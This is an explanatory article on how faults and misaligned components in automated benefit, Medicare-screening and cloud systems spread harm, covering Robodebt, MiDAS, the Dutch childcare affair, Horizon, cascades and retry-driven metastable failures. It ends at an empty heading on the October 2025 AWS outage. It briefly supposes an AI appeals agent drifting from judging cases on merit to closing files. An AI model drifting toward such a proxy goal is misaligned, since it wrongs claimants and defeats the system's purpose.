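# How misaligned components spread errors through automated systems that manage large populations

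## What is a machine-managed system, and when is a part of it misaligned?

A machine-managed system is a set of automated parts that together make or carry out decisions about many people, while humans review only some of those decisions. Benefit agencies, air traffic networks and cloud services work this way, as do a growing number of services that run on AI assistants. Each part, or component, has its own task and may be a written rule, an ordinary program, a model trained on past cases, or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly using tools and reading the results. Millions of people may depend on the same few components for years, so a small defect in one of them can do a lot of damage. The amount of damage and who is harmed depend on the kind of defect and on how the components connect.

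A hypothetical benefits agency decides 1 million cases a month through five components. Intake turns forms and pay slips into a record. Eligibility applies the rules to that record to determine whether the claimant qualifies, and for how much. A risk score, trained on past investigations, marks some claims for closer review. Payment sends or withholds the money. Appeals attaches a notice of reasons and rights to every decision and sorts incoming objections. A small staff reviews only the marked claims and the harder objections.

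### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as a departure of the service a system delivers from correct service, an error as the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the known or supposed cause of an error.

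Suppose intake drops the decimal point from pay slips in one layout. That flaw in the code is the fault, and it can have no effect for months until a slip in that layout comes in. The claimant's record then shows earnings of 90,000 instead of 900.00, which is an error. If the agency refuses the claim because of that record, the refusal is the failure. Many errors don't lead to a failure. In this case, a clerk may overwrite the figure, or no later step may use it.

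The chain can also run on from one component to the next. Eligibility receives the wrong record from intake, and although its own code is sound, it computes a wrong entitlement. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, intake has by then already failed as a component, and its failure acts on eligibility as a fault from outside. The agency as a whole fails only when wrong service reaches a person. (Usage varies. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment, follow an international vocabulary in which a fault is the state of an item that cannot do its job.)

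### Reliability over time

Over months and years the useful quantity is reliability. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines it as R(t), the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The hazard rate is the rate at which the units still working at time t fail in the next instant; units that have already failed drop out of the count. Across a wide variety of mechanical and electronic equipment the hazard rate starts high, while early defects come to light, stays low and level for most of the working life, and climbs again as parts wear out. On the level stretch it is a constant, λ, and then

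R(t) = exp(−λt)

with a mean time to failure of 1/λ, the simplest case in the handbook and the subject of NIST's *Exponential*.

A component with a hazard rate of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through its first year without failing and a 55% chance of getting through five years. Its mean time to failure is 100 months. If five such components fail independently, their reliabilities multiply, and the chance that all five get through the first year is also about 55%.

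NIST uses hazard rates only for items that nobody repairs. An agency patches its software, and the matching quantity for repaired systems is the average number of failures per unit of time. Software also doesn't wear out the way a bearing does. Much of its risk of failure comes from changes such as a new law, a new form or a new version of a model. The exponential formula therefore shows roughly how quickly small risks add up, but it doesn't reliably predict failures in any particular program.

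The same multiplication applies across the steps of a single case. Suppose each of the agency's five components handles 99.9% of cases correctly, their mistakes are independent, and any one mistake makes the decision wrong. Then 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5%, of decisions are correct. Out of 1 million cases a month, about 5,000 are decided wrongly.

### Random and systematic faults

Those 5,000 mistakes happen by chance, so a person who suffers one this month will almost certainly not suffer another next month. Engineers call such faults random. A systematic fault affects every case that has a given feature, every time. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes such a failure as tied to its cause "in a deterministic way" and removable only by changing the design, the procedures or something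 similar.

Suppose instead that the agency's components make no random mistakes, but the eligibility program has one flaw. When a claimant works for two employers at once, it counts the larger wage twice and wrongly refuses the claim. Of the 50,000 claimants with irregular earnings, 5,000 are in this position. The agency still makes 5,000 wrong decisions a month, and its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. But if the same million people have a case every month, the program refuses the same 5,000 people each time, as long as they keep both jobs. Random mistakes would fall mostly on different people each month.

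| | Random faults | One systematic fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per month | about 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People wronged in January and again in February | about 25 | 5,000 |
| People wronged at least once in a year | about 58,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions per affected person in a year | about 1 | 12 |

A claimant who is refused because of a random fault can usually apply again and get the right answer. But the program refuses a claimant with two jobs every time, and they can lose their tenancy after twelve missed payments, which would not happen after one late payment. Because of this flaw, the program refuses 10% of people with irregular earnings. That is twenty times the agency's average, so the average alone doesn't show how badly this group is affected. Running a second copy of the program won't catch these errors, because the copy has the same flaw.

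Systematic faults are also much harder to forecast. According to a note to IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict. The note appears in a mailing-list thread, *Systematic and random error in systems*.

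This makes the figure of 99.9% per component look optimistic. The standard classes software faults as systematic, and the agency consists almost entirely of software. A conventional program that mishandles one case in a thousand mishandles the same kind of case each time. Its mistakes look random only if the cases that trigger them arrive at random, a reading that Lundteigen and Rausand allow. Language models are a partial exception because they sample their output at random and may answer the same question differently twice. The scattered 5,000 are therefore closer to a best case than to a typical one.

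### Malfunction, wrong target and drift

The double-counted wage is a systematic malfunction. The eligibility program has the right aim, to calculate the correct entitlement, but fails to achieve it, just as an oven with a broken sensor burns bread at a setting of 180 degrees.

A wrongly specified target is a different problem. A bus driver whose bonus depends on punctuality drives past waiting passengers to stay on time. The company rewarded the wrong thing, although the driver and the bus both work properly. The agency's risk score could go wrong this way if its designers trained it to find claims like those in which past investigators recovered money. If the investigators mostly visited one district, the score will flag claims from that district more often, and it may still be very accurate by its own measure. Avižienis and colleagues call the underlying defect a specification fault, meaning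 that the service complies with its written description but the description did not capture what the system was for.

A drifting goal starts out right and then changes. A babysitter who has promised to get a child to sleep by eight might allow a story, then a snack, then a film, and by nine be trying only to have a quiet evening. An AI agent in the appeals component might begin by checking each refusal on its merits and, after months of backlog, come to treat closing files as its job. Researchers have begun to test whether agents do this over long runs.

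A misaligned component is one that reliably pursues a target different from the one the system exists to serve. A component pursues a target if, over many cases, its outputs land where that target would put them, which requires no wishes or awareness. This definition covers wrong targets and drifted goals but not malfunctions. Making a misaligned component better at its task can increase the harm. The punctual driver would leave more people at the stop if given a faster bus, whereas repairing the oven's sensor would end the harm. Testing against the specification can also miss misalignment, since a component that serves a badly written specification will pass.

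*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes a related statistical distinction by splitting AI models' errors into bias, the part that recurs in the same direction, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. On synthetic tasks with long sequences, larger models reduced bias much more than variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was erratic. This is some evidence against assuming that more capable components will mostly fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence is limited because bias in this sense includes systematic malfunctions, and an experiment that scores a model against a chosen target cannot show whether the target was a mistake.

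The definition also assumes people agree on what the system is for, and often they don't. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, attacks WISeR, an AI program that since January 2026 has screened certain doctor-ordered services in six states for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its contractors earn their fees from the savings that denials produce. If Medicare exists to pay for the care patients need, those fees push the screening toward the wrong goal. An official who thinks the purpose is to stop needless procedures might say the program has the right goal. We can't tell from the fee arrangement alone how many denials were wrong.

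### Three routes to large numbers of people

An error can reach a large population without spreading between components, because one rule applies to everyone. Eligibility runs the same code a million times a month, and the double-counting flaw affects all 5,000 people whose cases trigger it. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated program for collecting welfare debts, is a notorious real example.

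Errors can also pass from one part to another. When intake loses a decimal point, the wrong figure enters the record, the risk score treats it as sudden wealth and flags the claim, payment holds the money, and appeals, working from the same record, upholds the refusal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary factory in which an AI agent that forecasts demand misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent rushes in materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. All three respond sensibly to the information they received. The paper argues that AI agents are prone to such chains because they typically accept another agent's output without the sanity check that a person might make. Because the factory is imaginary,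 it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

Finally, many copies of a component can share the same defect. If a vendor sells the agency's intake program to thirty other agencies, all of them will lose the decimal point on the same layout of pay slip, even though they exchange no data. Copies also make checks that depend on agreement unreliable. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents built on one language model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If each agent missed one fraud in ten, five independent agents would all miss the same fraud once in 100,000 times, while five with an identical blind spot would all miss it one time in ten.

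Reliability engineering has names for two of these routes. Lundteigen and Rausand divide dependent failures into cascading failures, where one failure brings on the next, and common-cause failures, where several channels fail together for a shared reason. Both violate the multiplication rule's assumption that failures are independent. A faulty rule applied to everyone fits neither category, because only one component has gone wrong. Engineers who count failed components will record one fault, even though it causes the agency to issue 5,000 refusals a month.

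### What such systems decide now

Real agencies differ in how much they hand over to machines. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, automation helps process 600,000 pending claims, and an official told Congress in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But the department's inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters in its pension service that left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

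Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review within Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Staff still decide each claim, but the model influences who gets reviewed. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers who found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error. That figure covers reviews in general, not the model's selections specifically, but it gives an idea of the burden that reviews place on people whose claims are correct.

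Human review requires enough staff to do it. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees food stamps, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Meanwhile, states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to look for mistakes in food-stamp applications (Marketplace, 2026, *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors*).

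Australia has gone further in aged care. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets an older person's funding class from the data they collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the tool placed some people in a lower class of support even though their health had worsened, and that assessors could not override it. The health department has received 834 requests for internal review, but the number of wrong classifications could be higher or lower. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, which still has to pass the lower house. A separate government bill on disability insurance would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers the exercise of discretion.

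## How can one wrong rule in an automated agency harm so many people?

Australia's Robodebt programme used one wrong rule to calculate welfare debts. Between 2015 and 2019 the government claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Commissioner Catherine Holmes set out how it happened in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and the law blog barnoldlaw, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces her overview at length. (Amounts in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.)

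### The averaging rule

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, while employers told the tax office what they had paid over the year. DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years, but under Robodebt it also divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. When the average was more than a recipient could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, DHS concluded that it had overpaid them and demanded the money back.

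Suppose a worker called Dana earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lives on benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules, then an income of $1,000 reduces it by

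0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that makes a false debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525. DHS could add a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to about $6,078.

Averaging also understates Dana's earnings for the fortnights when she was working, but she gains nothing from this because she claimed no benefit then. A colleague who earned $1,000 every fortnight would face no false debt, because the average would match the real figure. The rule therefore goes wrong for people whose earnings vary, and many people claim benefit because their earnings have dropped. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

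Whether a person owed anything could depend on the employment period their employer entered. DHS often averaged earnings over that period, and employers were allowed to give the whole financial year. If Dana's employer had entered only the 13 fortnights she worked, the same rule would have given $2,000 for each of those fortnights and nothing afterwards, and her debt would have been zero.

The program also had ordinary malfunctions. It could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had declared. Averaging, by contrast, was a specification fault, because the program did what its designers intended but the law required the use of actual fortnightly income.

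### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures only started an inquiry. DHS staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records. In Dana's case, those records would have shown that she stopped earning when she said she did.

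Robodebt took most of this work away from staff, because the savings promised to the government depended on handling cases online with as few employees as possible. In September 2016 DHS moved from a limited release with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, without having properly evaluated its earlier trials.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. DHS asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it sent many letters to addresses that former recipients had left years earlier. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could expect most people not to respond once the automated system began. When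 people didn't respond, DHS averaged their income.

Responding did not necessarily protect people. A recipient could log in and confirm the employer's annual figure because it was correct, with no warning from DHS that it would then average that figure and raise a debt. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

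The programme's average wrongful claim was about $4,100. The government recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people by cutting their current benefits and taking their tax refunds and money from their bank accounts. The Federal Court notes many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

### The warnings, and what ended it

Officials knew of the legal problem before the programme started. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 DHS repeated in a briefing to ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

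By January 2017 the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. Ministers defended the programme and attacked its critics. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry, but DSS officials gave him a false explanation of why the department had dropped its earlier objection. In April 2017 he reported that the programme's rules reflected the law. For the next two years ministers and officials cited his report as proof that averaging was lawful.

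Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because averaging their income could not by itself prove that they owed anything. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Appeals can correct random mistakes one by one, but these appeals cancelled individual debts without changing the rule that produced them.

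In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft advice that averaging income was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. Two welfare recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. The Department of Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from that data. It then settled with Amato, and the court declared, about five years after the first legal advice on averaging, that averaged income could not establish a debt.

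The government cancelled or refunded the debts in 2020 and agreed to a class action settlement of about $112 million more, which the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the claimants used them to argue that officials had known the programme was unlawful or had not cared. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement with a further $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. People from whom the government took money can accept a fixed $1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment. The last assessed payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the programme ended.

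### Michigan, the Netherlands and the Post Office

Three other cases show the same route with different kinds of defect.

| System | Defective part | People harmed | How long it ran | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Rule that spread earnings evenly over fortnights | About 433,000 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automatic rules for finding fraud | About 44,000 false findings, some against the same person | October 2013 to August or September 2015 | Public outcry, federal pressure and a lawsuit |
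| Childcare benefits, the Netherlands | Risk model that used nationality, and an all-or-nothing recovery rule | Tens of thousands of families | Recovery rule from the mid-2000s to 2019, model from 2013 to 2020 | Journalists, members of parliament and a reversal by the highest administrative court |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Accounting software that produced false shortfalls | About 1,000 convicted, and thousands more who lost money | From 1999, with prosecutions until about 2015 | A lawsuit by 555 claimants, decided in 2019 |

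Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim was to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. The software worked through fixed sequences of yes-or-no questions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). It could flag a claimant, send a questionnaire, issue a finding of fraud and start collecting money without human involvement. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, wrote in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that a claimant who failed to return the questionnaire received a finding of fraud.

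MiDAS also averaged income. An earlier opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes an "income-spreading" formula that divided a quarter's earnings evenly among its weeks. The consequences were harsher than in Australia because Michigan added a 400% penalty. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man from whom the state demanded about $22,000 over a supposed overpayment of $4,300. The state seized more than $10,000 from him before anyone looked at his file.

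The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone (Michigan Public, 2017). Many accounts, including *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review in which staff found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Both percentages are shares of the fraud findings, so they don't show how MiDAS treated claimants in general.

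False fraud findings brought the agency money. Its funds rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, according to Charette, who also describes managers defending the system against internal warnings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) that it required staff to review every potential fraud case from August 2015; Charette dates the change to September. Refunds came too late for many people. More than a thousand had filed for bankruptcy, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). A court did not approve a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants until January 2024.

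In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a trained model and a strict repayment rule made each other's effects worse. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare allowance, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If staff found a problem, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of a €500 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Small gaps in paperwork thus led to ruinous debts. The repayment rule was the tax administration's reading of the law, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

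Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, was closer to a plain malfunction. Bugs sometimes made it look as though a branch was short of cash. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches liable for any shortfall and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The first volume of a public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. The bugs affected only some branches at some times, but the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as correct in every branch, which turned scattered software errors into debts and convictions. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that earlier versions of the software had not been reliable, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

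In all four cases, the pressure that ended the harm came largely from outside the agency. Courts played a part every time, usually after people had spent years challenging their cases individually.

### Did officials or software cause the harm?

Critics of the usual account of Robodebt can reasonably argue that it wrongly blames software. Ministers and officials chose an unlawful rule, hid it from Cabinet and kept it after lawyers had objected. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. A clerk could have done the averaging with a calculator, and staff in the 2015 trials handled cases by hand while relying on the same annual figures.

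The Michigan record also supports this view. Staff had some part in 22,589 of the fraud findings under review, and Charette reports that 44% of those were false too. After the agency put employees back in charge, a lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that they were still applying many of the same abusive standards. In the Netherlands, too, the harshest element was a reading of the law that judges had accepted.

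Manual checking had limited how many people DHS could pursue, and automation removed most of that limit, so an unlawful policy could reach far more people. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, DHS would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people. In the four years and four months that Robodebt lasted, it would have reached about 87,000. Even that number overstates the likely harm, because officers who contacted recipients and employers would have found the real pay dates in many cases. Staff who had to explain such debts to people by phone might also have resisted the policy.

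DHS could have hired thousands of officers to average incomes without asking questions, but that would have been expensive, and the plan's appeal was that it would save money. In practice, the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff, and the plan never achieved the promised savings. The best reading of the evidence is that officials caused the harm, and automation made it cheap enough to inflict on hundreds of thousands of people.

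A fair comparison between automated and human decisions has to include the mistakes people make. Carr notes that before MiDAS, the state auditor found that Michigan's agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, so some automation was a sensible response. But even when staff were involved, 44% of findings were false, which shows that having a human in the process does not protect claimants by itself.

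Still, 44% is about half of 85%. At the lower rate, roughly 17,700 of the computer-only findings would have been false, instead of 34,200. This comparison is rough, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases. The figures also don't include the rate of false findings under the old system, so it isn't clear whether MiDAS made the average accusation less reliable. But it did produce far more accusations. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after the launch.

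Software that is as accurate as human officers still harms more people if it handles more cases. Suppose DHS officers had wrongly pursued one person in five. At 20,000 files a year, that is 4,000 people. A program with the same error rate that sends 20,000 notices a week would wrongly pursue 208,000 people a year. It would also catch more real overpayments. But an agency that wants to run 52 times as many cases without harming more people than before needs an error rate 52 times lower, and DHS had removed the checks that might have lowered it.

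Three of these four systems ran on conventional software, and only the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on data. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes agencies around the world whose fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people, and attributes the problem partly to how little outsiders can see of how such systems work. Newer systems will take time to document. Michigan's last settlement came more than eight years after the automated findings stopped, and the full inquiry into Robodebt reported almost four years after the programme ended. Medicare's WISeR programme began only in January 2026, so an equally thorough account of its decisions may be years away.

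Learned models may also be harder to challenge successfully in court. Robodebt's central rule fits in one sentence, and anyone with payslips could show that it gave the wrong answer. When a risk score comes from thousands of learned weights, a claimant has no simple rule to disprove. Investigators would have to compare many people's outcomes to find a pattern of errors, and the agency usually holds that data.

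## How does a local fault bring down a whole network?

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, so people can lose a service because of a defect in a place they have never heard of. On 13 November 2026, work on a single device at a radio site in Arkansas halted departing flights across the United States. Robodebt, by contrast, did its harm without any fault spreading.

### When the surviving components take over the load

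Suppose the benefits agency's payment component runs on ten identical servers, each at 85% of capacity, and the others share the work of any server that fails. After one failure, nine servers do the work of ten, so each runs at about 94%. After a second, the remaining eight would each have to run at 106%. If overload makes a server fail, a third fails, the load on the last seven rises to 121%, and they soon fail too. Payments stop for everyone, although eight of the ten servers failed only because they were overloaded.

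More generally, N servers running at a fraction u of their capacity can lose k of their number as long as

k ≤ N(1 − u)

Ten servers running at 85% of capacity can lose one without overloading the rest, and ten at 75% can lose two. Spare capacity costs money every day but helps only on the rare days when something fails, so an agency under pressure to save will tend to let utilization rise.

Delays grow well before anything is overloaded. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average request spends 1/(1 − u) times as long at the server as the work takes, where u is the fraction of the server's capacity in use. That is 6.7 times as long at 85% of capacity and 18 times at 94%. The first failure in the example nearly triples this time without overloading any server. A program that gets no answer in time may send its request again, which adds to the load.

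In the example, an overloaded server stops working altogether, but many real servers slow down instead or turn away the requests they can't handle (load shedding). Eight servers that did this could still process about 94% of the payments.

### How far a chain of failures runs

If each failure causes R further failures on average, the first one leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

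1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. Raising R by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore increases the expected damage tenfold.

Operators would struggle to notice that rise, because most cascades stay small even when R is 0.99. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare independent events, 37% of initial failures cause no others. The standard deviation of cascade size is about 1,000, ten times the mean, so a few very large cascades account for much of the average. A year with only minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that R is low.

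When R is above 1, a cascade either dies out by chance or grows until it runs out of components to spread to. At R = 1.5, again with a Poisson distribution, 42% of cascades die out.

The calculation assumes that R stays constant and that each failure acts independently. Neither assumption holds for the ten servers, because the first failure causes no others and the second brings down eight servers. An engineer who estimated R from past single failures would have found it to be zero.

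### Thresholds

Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) models how the spread of failures depends on the connections between components. Each component fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold, φ. If φ is 18%, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a component with five neighbours (20%) but not one with six (about 17%).

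Watts called a component vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A single failure can sweep through a large network only if vulnerable components link up into a cluster that spans much of it. Let p(k) be the share of components with k links, ρ(k) the chance that such a component is vulnerable, and z the average number of links. Large cascades become possible when

Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) / z > 1

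The left-hand side is the average number of onward links through which a failure can spread after it reaches a neighbour, so it corresponds to R. In a random network with φ at 18%, this number exceeds 1 when components have between about 1 and 5.8 links on average. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it, most components have too many neighbours for one failed neighbour to make them fail.

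Large cascades are rare near the upper limit, but those that occur take down almost the entire network. Such a network might withstand hundreds of small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different.

Watts's rule suits people and institutions that watch what others do, such as banks deciding whether to withdraw credit. It suits servers less well, because a server responds to the amount of extra work it receives rather than the share of its neighbours that have failed. Watts also placed the links at random and left out repairs, while engineers design real networks around hubs and send people to fix them. Extra links have a protective effect in his model but may not in real networks, because if one device can flood everything it can reach, each new link gives the flood another path.

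### Two networks that need each other

In September 2003 a blackout spread across Italy. Power stations shut down, which disabled parts of the communications network that controlled the grid, and those failures shut down more power stations. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this kind of dependence by pairing each component in one network with a partner in the other. A component works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

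Suppose that initial damage spares a random share p of the components in one network, and that components in both have c randomly placed links on average. The share x still working when the cascade ends satisfies

x = p(1 − e^(−cx))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a component still has a link to the working part of its network. The equation squares it because the condition must hold in both networks. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

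With four links per component, a single network's working core shrinks gradually and lasts until the damage removes 75% of the components. Two interdependent networks collapse once the damage passes about 39%, when the share of components still working drops from 31% to practically zero. An operator watching the system decline would get little warning of the collapse.

This sudden collapse depends on the assumptions that no component can work without its partner and that any group cut off from the main network fails at once. Real control centres have batteries, real power stations have manual controls, and parts of a grid can sometimes run alone. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, who had helped develop the model, showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if enough components can work without a partner. The model also ignores load, so it can't represent the ten servers. It gives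 a good reason to look for mutual dependence, but its percentages don't apply to any particular power grid or agency.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Repairing the original fault doesn't always end an outage. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes breakdowns that begin with a trigger, such as a burst of demand, and continue after the trigger has gone because of a feedback loop. The paper treats the loop as the root cause, since a system that keeps the loop remains vulnerable to the next trigger.

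Retries are the standard example. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates one server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. For 200 seconds the clients send 20 requests a second, then demand returns to normal. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full and the server is doing almost no useful work.

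With 90 requests waiting, a new one takes about 9 seconds to reach the front, and by then its sender has timed out and sent another copy. If each request is sent four times, 9.5 requests a second become 38. The server still works at full speed, but it is processing requests that nobody is waiting for any more. Without retries, a backlog of 100 would clear in about 200 seconds, because the server can answer half a request a second more than it receives.

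Alvaro and colleagues then replaced the detailed simulation with a simpler random process that tracks the number of requests in the queue and the number due to be retried. For each combination, they calculated which way the system would most probably move. The queue tends to empty when few requests are waiting, but tends to fill once the number waiting passes a turning point of about 65 to 100, depending on the calculation. They define a metastable state by how rarely the system escapes from it, which also lets them estimate how long recovery will take. In the simulation, limiting arrivals to 8 a second, only 16% below normal demand, ended the failure quickly.

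Several of the researchers behind the paper work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. They report that models of three or fewer servers could reproduce many of the problems they studied. The simple process gave accurate predictions only after they adjusted it to match simulation runs, so engineers still need a faithful simulation of their own system.

A later analysis, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), instead traces the cause to the interaction between components that each respond sensibly to trouble. In its retry loop, a client program resends unanswered requests while the server works through its queue. Processing the duplicates slows the server, which leads the client to send more of them. In the paper's simulation, the server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. It recovers from a small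 surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit.

This explanation suggests an alternative to the usual remedy of turning away some clients. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a server can avoid the trap by answering first attempts before repeated ones. Making clients wait longer before each new attempt also works, but adds delay. They also describe a metastable failure without overload at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. An alarm that detects only overload could miss such a failure.

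Retry loops have caused outages. In September 2015, storage servers for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, did not receive a response from an internal directory in time and took themselves offline. They kept resending their requests, which left AWS without enough capacity to repair the directory. Engineers paused the requests, added capacity and restarted the service, which had been running at close to full capacity (Fortune, 2015).

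*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. The survey attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites the 22 cases as empirical confirmation of the theory. They confirm that the mechanism occurs in practice, but they can't show how common it is, because the survey relied largely on incidents that companies chose to describe publicly.

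### The AWS outage of October 2025

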